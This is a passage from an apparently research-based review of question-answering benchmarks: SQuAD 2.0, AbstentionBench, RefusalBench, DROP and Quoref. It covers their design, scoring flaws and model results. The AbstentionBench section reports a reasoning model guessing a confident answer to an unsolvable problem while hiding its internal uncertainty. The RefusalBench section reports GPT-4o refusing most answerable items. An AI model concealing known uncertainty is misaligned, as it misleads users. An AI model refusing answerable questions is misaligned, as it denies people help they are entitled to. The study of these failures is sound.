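These figures assume that the proportion of unanswerable questions changes but the kinds of questions do not. They support Rajpurkar and colleagues' explanation of why tuning the threshold on the development set helped. If one question in ten lacked an answer, the tuned system would withhold many good answers. Part of a high SQuAD 2.0 score therefore comes from knowing the proportion of unanswerable questions in advance, and users of real systems seldom know it.

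Asai and Choi explain that Natural Questions instead uses an F1 that combines precision and recall on the questions that have answers, so a system can't score well by always abstaining. Abstaining correctly earns no credit and only avoids a wrong answer that would lower precision.

### Simple questions outside SQuAD

A system that has learned to check whether a passage supports an answer should be able to do so on other text, especially when the questions are easy. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with a dataset called ACE-whQA. They built it from ACE, a corpus in which annotators had marked events along with their times and places. The questions are about where or when an event happened, and each passage is a single sentence. A program drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

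The dataset has 238 answerable questions and 496 unanswerable ones. Of the unanswerable questions, 250 are called competitive because the sentence contains a time or place of the right type that belongs to something else. For example, "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" is paired with a question about where she lost her seat. Mexico is a place, but it is where she went afterwards. The other 246 are non-competitive because the sentence contains nothing of the right type. For example, "He was arrested for his crimes" is paired with a question about when he was arrested, but the sentence contains no time.

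Sulem and colleagues fine-tuned the large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 and ran it on both datasets:

| Questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 development set, answerable | 83.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 development set, unanswerable | 78.4 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 62.4 |
| ACE-whQA, competitive | 20.8 |
| ACE-whQA, non-competitive | 28.5 |

On unanswerable questions, F1 is the percentage on which the model abstains. The model therefore answered 79% of the competitive questions. It also answered 72% of the non-competitive ones, although those sentences contained no span of the type the question asked for.

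The result for non-competitive questions is more revealing, because it should be easy to notice that a sentence contains no date. A likely cause is SQuAD 2.0's requirement that the passage contain a plausible answer to each unanswerable question. This made the test harder, but it also meant that models trained on the dataset saw few unanswerable questions without a plausible answer, so they seem to have had little chance to learn to recognize them.

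Some of the drop comes from the questions being short and oddly worded, since F1 fell by 21 points even on the answerable ones. Still, the rate of correct abstention fell by 50 points on the non-competitive questions and 58 on the competitive ones, far more than unfamiliar wording alone would explain. The BERT model was also well behind the best SQuAD 2.0 systems of 2021, and a stronger one might have done better.

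### How models decide to abstain

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, studied how training on unanswerable questions changes the way models answer. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a variant of BERT that learns to predict whole spans) once on SQuAD 1.1 and once on SQuAD 2.0. Then they added a misleading sentence to each passage, much as Jia and Liang did, and tested all the models on answerable questions.

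Training on SQuAD 2.0 did not reduce RoBERTa's drop in F1, but it changed the mistakes the model made. The version trained on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 91.5 to 70.5 F1, and the version trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 84.8 to 58.0. The SQuAD 1.1 version switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 version did so on only 8.0%, but it switched from a right answer to abstaining on another 20.5%. It often rejected the misleading sentence but failed to take the answer from the correct one.

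When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the version trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 75.1 under attack, 4.6 points higher than the one trained on SQuAD 1.1. The gains for BERT and SpanBERT were 5.8 and 7.2 points. The gain was smaller on five other question-answering datasets, where models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and forced to answer averaged 42.3 F1 under attack, compared with 39.3 for models trained on SQuAD 1.1. Training on unanswerable questions had taught the models something useful about spans that don't fit the question. In ordinary use, though, models need the option to abstain because some questions have no answer.

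Their next attack aimed to make the models abstain wrongly. For example, for a question about which choice is typically left independent, they added the claim that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The passage still contained the original sentence with the right answer, "encoding". The attack lowered the F1 scores of the three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 by 57 to 61 points, to between 21 and 29. The models switched from a correct answer to an abstention on 38 to 45% of the questions.

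Tran and colleagues suggest that these models find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if the two conflict, paying little attention to the rest of the passage. Such a rule would work well on SQuAD 2.0's many entity swaps, antonyms and negations. It fails when one sentence conflicts with the question but another answers it, whereas a careful reader would notice both sentences.

### Questions people really asked

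The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions knew the questions had no answer, whereas someone who types a question into a search engine usually hopes for one. Asai and Choi studied two datasets of the second kind: Natural Questions, which consists of Google queries, and TyDi QA, which consists of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote without knowing the answer. In both, annotators then looked for an answer in a Wikipedia article and found none for 50% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA.

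Asai and Choi measured how often different methods, and people, correctly judged whether a question was answerable:

| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Model that sees only the question | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Model that sees the question and the text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |
| One annotator against another | 78.9% | 86.9% | – |
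| One annotator against the majority | 85.6% | 94.0% | – |

Seeing the text raised accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 10 on Natural Questions and 9 on TyDi QA, even though the articles in those two datasets run to dozens of paragraphs and hold much more information. The comparison is imperfect because each dataset had its own model. The one for TyDi QA was a basic multilingual BERT, though the one for Natural Questions was close to the best available. People also often disagreed about Natural Questions, so some of the remaining errors come from disputes about what counts as an answer.

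Asai and Choi examined 450 of these questions from Natural Questions to find out why they had no answer. The largest group, 38%, were too vague or badly formed to answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album". Another 25% asked for a simple fact that the chosen article didn't contain. A further 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave, and 6% needed information from several paragraphs. Only 3% had a false premise. The last 8% were mislabeled because the annotator had missed an answer on the page. In the five TyDi QA languages they examined, between 50 and 74% of the questions asked for a simple fact and had been paired with the wrong article.

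Many natural questions are thus unanswerable because the search engine returned the wrong page or because the rules require one paragraph to contain the whole answer. The model recognised vague queries with an error rate of only 7.2%, but a model that saw only the question did almost as well, at 8.5%. On simple factual questions paired with the wrong article, which most closely resemble SQuAD 2.0's questions, the error rate was 24.1%. For example, when asked who sang "angel of my life" and given an article about a different song, "My Life", the model confidently answered Billy Joel.

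Deciding whether to answer was also a large part of the remaining difficulty. When Asai and Choi gave their Natural Questions model information on which questions had answers, its F1 for picking the right paragraph rose from 75.8 to 84.6, compared with 73.4 for a single human annotator.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

The systems described so far had all trained on thousands of examples of the task. Today's language models can answer such questions without that training, and users ask them questions of every kind. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, totaling more than 35,000 questions, to test when 20 of these models abstain. Besides the four kinds above, the collection covers matters of opinion and questions whose intent is unclear. A model can abstain by expressing doubt, asking for clarification or pointing out what is wrong with the question, with no set phrase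 required.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response counted as an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and recognised 83% of the real abstentions, so the results probably understate how often models abstained. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
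|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, raised accuracy but lowered recall by 28 points in one pair and 20 in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this training rewards definite answers because its problems nearly always have one. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained about as well as the models without reasoning training.

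One of the failures shows how this happens. The researchers took a mathematics problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and kept only the final question and its four answer options. In its reasoning, s1.1 identified the ladder's length as missing. It tried 5 metres, then 6, looked for a length that would fit one of the options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. Guessing is sensible in an exam, where multiple-choice questions usually have an answer, but the model's final answer gave no sign of its uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports more generally that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but don't indicate this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction to abstain when information is missing helped both kinds of model.

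AbstentionBench includes a sample of SQuAD 2.0, with an instruction to use only the information in the passage. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, part of a public library of AI tests, reports a partial rerun in which Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions in this sample. That recall is close to the 78.4% that Sulem and colleagues got from BERT after training it on the dataset, but the rerun used at most 100 questions, about half of them unanswerable, so the margin of error is around 12 points. Llama's SQuAD 2.0 result would have been a poor guide to its results on other kinds of questions. In the same run, it abstained on 91% of questions about things nobody knows, 50% of questions with doubtful assumptions and 37% of medical questions that lacked the patient's details.

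Recall also doesn't count unnecessary abstentions. In the rerun, only 54% of the model's abstentions across all datasets were on questions that called for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models rarely abstained unnecessarily on most datasets. The two results are hard to reconcile, but they show why a test should report both missed and unnecessary abstentions.

### Newer tests, with and without a document

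SQuAD 2.0's task has become more important because many products now fetch documents and have a language model answer from them. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this setting. It started with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all its leading models answered correctly when given the right passage. Language models then altered the question or passage to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. Some changes were mild enough that a good reader should still answer. This produced 1,600 test items. An expert checked a sample and accepted 93% of it.

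The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly refused 73.0% of the items that called for refusal. This measure is stricter than SQuAD 2.0's, because a refusal counts only if the model also names the right kind of flaw. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the flawed items, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones. With several documents instead of one, the best refusal accuracy was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell to 36.1%.

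Labs have since replaced all these models. Pan and colleagues tested three later ones on parts of AbstentionBench, and again recall varied with the kind of question:

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description lacks the answer (BBQ) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Arithmetic problem lacks a needed fact (UMWP) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise (QAQA) | 56% | 59% | 67% |
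| Answer has recently changed (FreshQA) | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The samples seem to be small, perhaps a few dozen unanswerable questions each, so differences of a few points mean little. BBQ is the closest of these to SQuAD 2.0. In one BBQ item, the only context is that a counsellor was advising Betty and James, and the question is which of them wants to study science or engineering. The models did much better on such questions than on questions with false premises.

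The low FreshQA scores may be due to outdated labels. AbstentionBench treats a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the original models' training had ended. The three later models may have learned the new answers, in which case they were right to answer.

Two other tests pair each unanswerable item with a matching one that has an answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. Removing the correct option raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and some models abstained often even when it was there. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. Across 263 pairs of tasks, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy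 of 59.5%. Neither test supplies a passage, but the paired design would also suit SQuAD 2.0, because a model can't do well on both halves by always answering or always abstaining.

### The case for the narrower skill

SQuAD 2.0 still tests a useful part of reading, which is checking whether a text supports an answer. For many purposes, this matters more than self-knowledge. Suppose a lawyer asks what notice period a contract requires, and the contract doesn't specify one. A model may be confident, and right, that the usual period is 30 days, but the correct reply is still that this contract doesn't specify one. A model that relied only on its own confidence would get this wrong. Sulem and colleagues criticise relying on SQuAD 2.0 alone, but they regard recognising missing information as a central part of comprehension and point to practical uses, such as extracting the details of events from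 news reports.

They found evidence, too, that a model can learn this skill in a more general form. Before training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, they trained it on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Its labels record whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and "neither" is close to what "not stated in the passage" means. They also tried a version with only two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction":

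| F1 | SQuAD 2.0 only | With MNLI, three labels | With MNLI, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 development set | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| ACE-whQA, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| ACE-whQA, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

The three-label training raised correct abstention by 47 points on the non-competitive questions and more than doubled it on the competitive ones, but it raised the SQuAD 2.0 score by only one point. The two-label version scored slightly higher on SQuAD 2.0, perhaps by chance, so anyone using that score to choose between them would have picked the model that was much worse at abstaining on ACE-whQA.

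## How much of DROP's difficulty came from its adversarial baseline?

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) has questions that require arithmetic, counting and comparison. While crowdworkers wrote them, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, ran BiDAF in the background as an adversary and accepted only questions that it got wrong. The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, by contrast, never saw a model's answers. BERT scored 32.7 F1 on the finished DROP test, and people scored 96.4.

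BiDAF and BERT can only copy spans from the passage, and a large share of DROP's answers aren't in the passage, so the adversary is probably not the only cause of the gap.

### Writing questions against BiDAF

Dua and colleagues first collected about 7,000 passages from Wikipedia. In pilot trials, they had found it easiest to write hard questions about passages that narrate a series of events and contain many numbers. They therefore chose summaries of American football games, history articles, and other passages with at least twenty numbers.

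Each worker received five random passages and earned $5 for writing at least 12 questions on any of them, which took about half an hour. The instructions gave examples of five kinds of question: adding or subtracting, finding a minimum or maximum, counting, selecting, and comparing. BiDAF answered each question live, and workers could submit only the questions it got wrong. BiDAF was no longer among the best models, but it was the easiest one to run as a server. Dua and colleagues included it so that workers would learn to avoid easy questions.

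Workers also answered their own questions with one or more spans from the passage or the question, a date, or a number. They could give a number only if the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?"

This produced 96,567 questions for about $60,000, with 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for a hidden test set. Other workers then gave at least two more answers to each development and test question, or marked it as invalid. Dua and colleagues removed the invalid questions, which were 0.7% of the data. Agreement between workers was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was higher for numbers (0.81) than for spans (0.62).

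One passage describes the sale of a 1981 painting for $16.3 million, "well above its $12 million high estimate". The question is how many dollars above the estimate it sold for, and the answer is 4,300,000. BiDAF returned "$16.3 million". It had found the right sentence and the number to subtract from, but it could not return the difference.

BiDAF could have answered another item correctly. In the passage, King Charles sails to Castile in 1517 and travels to Barcelona, in Aragon, in May 1518. The question is whether he went to Castile or Barcelona first. BiDAF answered "Aragon", which wasn't one of the options.

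Some questions passed the adversarial check although they need no special reasoning, because the check only required BiDAF to be wrong. One passage introduces an "Annual Financial Report" and then calls it the AFR, and a worker asked what AFR stands for. A reader would find this question trivial, but BiDAF returned a phrase about a Big Four audit firm.

Dua and colleagues sorted a sample of 350 questions by hand. Subtraction was the most common operation, at 28.8%, followed by selection (19.4%), comparison (18.2%) and counting (16.5%). A question could need more than one of these. Only 3.7% depended on coreference, which means working out that two expressions refer to the same thing. Quoref, another dataset with an adversarial baseline, was meant to test that skill.

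### The first scores

All the models in this table were trained on DROP's training questions. QANet is a reading network somewhat stronger than BiDAF, and NAQANet is QANet as extended by Dua and colleagues to handle numbers.

| System | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| QANet, passage only | 2.3 |
| QANet, question only | 8.6 |
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| QANet | 28.4 |
| BERT (large) | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| People | 96.4 |

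DROP's F1 is stricter than SQuAD's in that an answer scores zero if its numbers differ from those in the reference answer, however many other words match. DROP's human score is more generous than SQuAD's, because the researchers worked together to answer 560 test questions themselves.

BiDAF had failed every question in DROP, but the version that checked the workers' questions had apparently trained on SQuAD 1.1, where it scored 66.8 exact match. After training on DROP, the same design scored 27.5 and answered about a quarter of the questions exactly. The questions were hard for one particular set of learned parameters, and training on DROP removed some of that difficulty.

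BERT's lead over BiDAF was also unusually small on DROP, at under five points of exact match on the test set, compared with 18 on SQuAD 1.1. Because BERT is much better at reading comprehension, such a small gain means that something other than reading ability probably limited both models' scores.

### Answers that aren't in the passage

Dua and colleagues report that 45% of the training questions have no answer that a model could copy from the passage. They left these questions out when training BiDAF, QANet and BERT, because the models could not represent the answers.

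The live BiDAF had the same limitation. It was bound to fail on any question whose answer wasn't a span in the passage, so the check couldn't separate hard questions of this kind from easy ones. The question "How many more dollars" would have passed even if the two prices had been $5 and $2.

The scores by type of answer show how much this matters. Multiplying each type's share of the development set by BERT's F1 on it gives the number of points it added to the total:

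| Answer | Share of questions | BERT's F1 | Points added | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 9.2 | 52.8 |
| Single span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 22.2 | 9.5 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100% | | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The total matches the reported development score of 33.4, apart from rounding. Almost four-fifths of the lost points come from questions with numerical answers. BERT still scored 14.8 on these because some of the numbers appear in the passage, such as the length of the longest field goal.

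BERT scored 70.1 on DROP's single-span questions, about 20 points less than the large BERT model scores on SQuAD 1.1. DROP's span questions were therefore harder than SQuAD's, but much easier than BERT's overall DROP score of 33 would suggest.

These figures put a rough limit on the adversary's direct effect. If 45% of the development questions also have answers that do not appear in the passage, they account for about 45 of BERT's 66.7 lost points, whichever questions of that kind were chosen. About 22 points remain. BERT loses roughly 10% of the available points even on SQuAD 1.1, and at that rate it would lose five or six on the other 55% of DROP. That leaves about 16 points, or a quarter of the total loss, for everything that made the questions with copyable answers harder than SQuAD's.

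Other causes besides the BiDAF check contributed to those 16 points. The instructions asked for comparisons and sorting, and the passages were full of numbers that a model could confuse. BERT's training was also crude. When an answer occurred several times in a passage, Dua and colleagues treated the first occurrence as the correct one, so on a question with the answer "2", BERT might have been trained to point to an unrelated 2.

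### Letting the models calculate

The best way to test this explanation is to keep the questions the same and change what a model can return. Dua and colleagues did this with NAQANet, which reads the passage as QANet does but can also copy from the question, return a count from 0 to 9, or add and subtract numbers from the passage. For arithmetic, it gives each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and a program adds up the signed numbers. To answer the painting question, it would need to give 16.3 million a plus, 12 million a minus and every other number a zero.

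Adding only the count option to QANet raised test F1 from 28.4 to 32.8, and adding only arithmetic raised it to 43.0. With all the options, the model reached 47.0. Nearly 19 points of DROP's apparent difficulty for QANet thus came from the model's output format.

NAQANet still made strange mistakes, because it chose the sign of each number separately. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about Bangkok's 55,893 Chinese and 48,341 European residents. When asked how many more Chinese nationals there were than Europeans, NAQANet assigned a minus sign to the first number and zero to all the others, so it answered −55,893.

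Andor and colleagues instead had BERT choose a small program, such as the difference of two numbers, and select the numbers from the text. A calculator then ran the program, so BERT no longer had to do the arithmetic. It still had to work out the operation from the question and match "European nationals" to "from Europe". For Bangkok, it chose 55,893 − 48,341, which gives 7,552.

These are their development scores, with Dua and colleagues' BERT for comparison:

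| Model | Numbers | Single spans | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT that copies spans | 14.8 | 70.1 | 33.4 |
| BERT with sums and differences | 66.1 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| The same, plus "100 minus *n*" | 80.5 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Final ensemble of six models | 84.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 |

The basic calculator model scored 36.5 points higher than the BERT model that could only copy. Weighted by their share of the dataset, questions with numeric answers account for about 32 points of that gain and questions with single-span answers for about 4. The improvement on spans can't come from arithmetic. Andor and colleagues used a newer version of BERT and a better training method, so the original score of 32.7 also understated how well BERT could read.

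The final ensemble scored 81.8 on the hidden test set in the same year that DROP appeared. The questions were still ones that BiDAF had failed to answer, so a pre-trained model with a calculator could overcome most of any difficulty the adversarial baseline had added.

Arithmetic didn't help much without good reading, though. Dua and colleagues also tried three semantic parsers, which turn a question into a formal query and run it on a table extracted from the passage. These could count, filter and compare, but the best scored 11.5 F1. In a sample of 60 questions, only 25% of the extracted tables contained the information needed to answer. So DROP does require reading, but its first headline scores mostly measured whether a model could produce the right type of answer.

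### The adversary's influence on the writers

BiDAF may also have made DROP harder indirectly, by changing what people wrote. A worker with 12 questions to finish in half an hour would soon notice that questions with calculated answers always got past BiDAF. Workers may have written some of the 45% for this reason, and it would be wrong to attribute those questions to the answer format alone, as the calculation above does.

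Andor and colleagues' results fit this idea. Combinations of their programs could produce the exact answer to 80.0% of the development questions before they added "100 minus *n*" and 88.8% afterwards, so nearly one question in eleven seems to need this operation. Their example asks what percentage of the national population does not live in Bangkok, when the passage gives the 12.6% who do. A worker could add "not" to a question about a stated percentage and turn an easy lookup into a question that BiDAF was certain to fail. SQuAD 2.0's workers used negation in much the same way to make questions unanswerable.

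This doesn't prove that BiDAF caused the pattern, because the instructions asked for subtraction anyway. Dua and colleagues report no control set written by similar workers with the same passages and instructions but without BiDAF, so the two influences can't be separated. Later researchers made such comparisons for other datasets, but the size of the indirect effect in DROP is unknown. It could be large if workers would otherwise have gone back to writing SQuAD-style questions, or close to zero if the examples would have been enough to prevent that.

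The instructions given to crowdworkers also shaped DROP's questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined how far crowdworkers repeat patterns from the examples they receive, and the pattern it lists for DROP is "How many" followed by words such as "field goals", "yards" or "years". Across the datasets in the study, models trained on the full data scored about 10.5% higher on questions that followed such patterns. Filtering with BiDAF didn't prevent this repetition, because a repetitive question passed as long as BiDAF couldn't answer it.

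The low partial-input scores were also weak evidence that DROP had few artefacts, although Dua and colleagues hoped they showed this. A model given only the question scored 8.6 F1, and one given only the passage scored 2.3. But each model could only copy its answer from the text it was given, so neither could return a calculated number. They would have scored poorly even if the numbers had been easy to guess.

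Models that could calculate did much better with damaged input. *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021) found that some of the leading models on the DROP leaderboard still scored roughly 35 to 61 F1 with completely garbled questions. They could also answer many comparison questions without the relevant text. These scores suggest that much of DROP needs less careful reading than its designers intended, although the models may still have used words that survived the garbling, such as "yards" and "longest".

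### The scoring faults of 2023

Language models later replaced systems that had separate components for extracting spans and calculating sums. Their free-text answers caused problems for a scoring program designed to compare short answers.

Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of openly available language models, in autumn 2023. Most models scored below 10 F1, and their scores bore little relation to their results on other tests. On the discussion page for the change, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had answered the first question correctly with "10" and received no credit.

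The prompt contained several worked examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. After answering, a model would often continue the pattern by starting a new passage. Mistral's output was "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage:" with invented text. The scoring program turned the reference answer into "10.0", as it did with all numbers. But it split the model's output only at ordinary spaces and a few other separators, not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage" as one item, didn't recognise the number, and left it as "10", which didn't match "10.0".

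Hugging Face found another fault with the help of Zeno, a team that analyses model outputs. The testing program cut off each model's output at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became "12", and no model got a single decimal answer right. The same rule hurt models that copied the format of the examples well. After giving the right answer, they started a new passage and kept writing until its first full stop, and the extra words lowered their F1.

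Cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead brought the DROP scores back into line with the models' other results, but it couldn't restore the missing decimals. The company estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples, and an update of the full leaderboard had already taken eight years of processor time. It removed DROP until someone wrote a better scoring program. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user lists six benchmarks in the leaderboard's second version, and DROP isn't one of them.

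The testing code had followed DROP's official scoring rules closely, so careless copying didn't cause the low scores. The rules suited the systems of 2019, which returned only a span or number, but failed when the output format changed. The first BERT score was also low partly because the model's output didn't match the kind of answer the test required.

### DROP in recent model reports

Developers and researchers still use DROP, but under different conditions. In 2019, systems trained on tens of thousands of DROP questions, and the main comparison used a hidden test set. Language models now usually get zero to three worked examples in the prompt. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, gives three by default and runs the 9,536 development questions, which have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. Inspect Evals' *DROP* also uses three examples but reports simple accuracy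 instead of F1. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives no examples and presents the question as a chat message.

| Source | System | Examples from DROP | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dua and colleagues | NAQANet | Training set | F1, hidden test | 47.0 |
| Andor and colleagues | BERT with calculator | Training set | F1, hidden test | 81.8 |
| OpenAI, to July 2025 | o1 | 3 in prompt | F1 | 90.2 |
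| DeepSeek, 2026 | V4-Pro-Base | 1 in prompt | F1 | 88.7 |

The DeepSeek figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab's report on its new models. It compares three base models, which have not yet been trained to respond to users. They score 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 on DROP. The last two have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, but they tie on DROP because the report counts gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, they score 30.1 and 55.2.

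In October 2026, *Fusion is the New Mutation* reported a validation score of 84.0% for a workflow that links several prompts to a language model. The first prompt sorts each question into counting, arithmetic, comparison, dates or span extraction, categories close to those in the workers' original instructions. The search for better workflows raised the score by only 1.1 points over the best starting version.

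OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public table of results that the company stopped updating in July 2025, describes DROP as saturated for its newer models. GPT-4.1 scored 79.4, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 81.0, and the smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, 82.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order was reversed, with scores of 66.3, 65.0 and 50.3. GPT-4.1 nano is unlikely to have been the best reader of the three, and differences in how the models phrased their answers may explain their order on DROP. The reasoning model o3 scored 80.6 on DROP at its default setting and 89.8 when it could reason for longer.

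Models also lose marks on flawed questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 DROP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 41 for being ambiguous or badly written and corrected the answers to 6 more. Together these made up 19% of the sample, compared with the 0.7% that DROP's own validators had marked as invalid. Many of the removed questions probably looked fine to a worker who had one answer in mind, but they allowed other answers that the reference list didn't include. The true rate could be higher, because this method misses any flawed question for which every model gave the recorded answer.

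On average, 77% of the models' errors on the original questions were due to the benchmark. On the 209 questions that remained, OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes at its highest reasoning setting, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made three. OpenAI's table lists an F1 of 81.5 for the same GPT-4o. The prompts and samples differ, but the contrast suggests that most of the marks GPT-4o lost there had little to do with reading or arithmetic.

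The cleaned questions also exposed some real model errors that bad labels had obscured. Among the remaining failures, Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models wrongly answered questions about which of two events happened second. They generated more questions of this form, and three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small, failed on over 85% of them. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly placed the Russian blocking of Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but then answered that the blocking came second.

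## Did Quoref's adversary produce questions that require coreference?

Nearly half of DROP's questions had answers that BiDAF couldn't return, so it is hard to tell what the adversary contributed. Quoref makes this easier to judge. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) also accepted only questions that a model got wrong, but every answer is a span or set of spans from the passage, and they wanted the questions to test one skill, resolving coreference.

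Coreference is when two or more expressions refer to the same thing. In "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", an example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025), "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person.

One Quoref paragraph about Byzantine pastimes begins with tavli, known in English as backgammon, and moves on to tzykanion, a form of polo. The next sentence gives the origin of "the game", and the one after says that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". A worker asked for the Byzantine name of the game that Basil excelled at. To answer, a reader has to link "it" to "the game" and "the game" to tzykanion. A program that only looks for the Byzantine name of a game could just as easily return tavli.

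Other questions involve coreference but can be answered without resolving it. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) describe one in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, about a film plot in which "Frankie calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job". The reader must give the first name of the person who wants to quit. Strictly speaking, this requires knowing that "he" is Frankie, but a program can find the sentence by matching the words "wants to quit" and return the only name in it.

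### Writing questions against BERT

Dasigi and colleagues took their paragraphs from Wikipedia. About 40% were film plots, whose many characters made it easier to write hard questions. The rest came from articles on art and architecture, geography, history and music. The dataset has 24,354 questions on 4,702 paragraphs, with 19,399 for training, 2,418 for development and 2,537 for a hidden test set. The paragraphs are more than twice as long as SQuAD's.

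The workers had to find phrases that refer to the same person, place or thing, and write questions that test whether a reader has understood the link. One example of a good question was where the final king of the Fifth Dynasty built his pyramid, because the passage gives the location in a sentence that calls him "Unas". An example of a bad question was who withdrew from the race in June 2004, because the name appears in the same sentence as those words. The 21 workers had passed a two-stage selection and earned $7 for ten questions, which took about 20 minutes. They didn't have to mark the phrases they had in mind, so the dataset doesn't record which link each question is meant to test.

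As with DROP, a model answered each question in the background. Quoref used the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, and workers could submit a question only if BERT's answer didn't match theirs. Dasigi and colleagues chose it because it was the most effective model that was fast enough. They used it to catch questions with obvious word clues and didn't expect it to be good at coreference. In the instructions, they warned workers that a question wasn't necessarily good just because the AI got it wrong.

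Some questions may have passed the adversary even though BERT nearly answered them. Several published examples ask for only part of a name. One asks for the first name of the person who was close friends with Lamb, and the answer is "John", from "John Motteux". If the check required identical text, BERT could have returned the full name and still been marked wrong. *Beat the AI* avoids this problem by accepting partial matches.

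### The 78% figure

Dasigi and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen questions and judged that 78 required resolving coreference. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be from 70% to 86%.

The other 22 questions involved coreference but didn't depend on it. In one paragraph, Bristol is the only city named, and a later sentence mentions that "the city was bombed". A model that can recognise city names can answer which city was bombed without using anything else in the question or the passage.

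In the same sample, 69% of the questions involved a pronoun, 54% a noun phrase such as "her mother", and 32% both. That means 91% involved at least one, so these counts must include some questions that don't require coreference. Answering 10% of the questions also required common sense. For example, to answer how Arieh's wife dies, a reader has to infer that Fania is his wife, because the passage only describes them as the mother and father of the same boy.

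The 78% also depends on what counts as coreference. A third question about the Byzantine paragraph is which cities had tzykanion stadiums. The answer is five cities, all named in the paragraph's last sentence. Dasigi and colleagues include such questions but describe the relation as more nebulous than ordinary coreference. Porada found that standard coreference datasets also define the term inconsistently and that models rank differently across them.

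The figure also doesn't measure the adversary's contribution, because Dasigi and colleagues report no comparison set of questions written without BERT. Careful instructions and selected workers alone might have produced a similar share.

### From 0 to 66.4 after retraining

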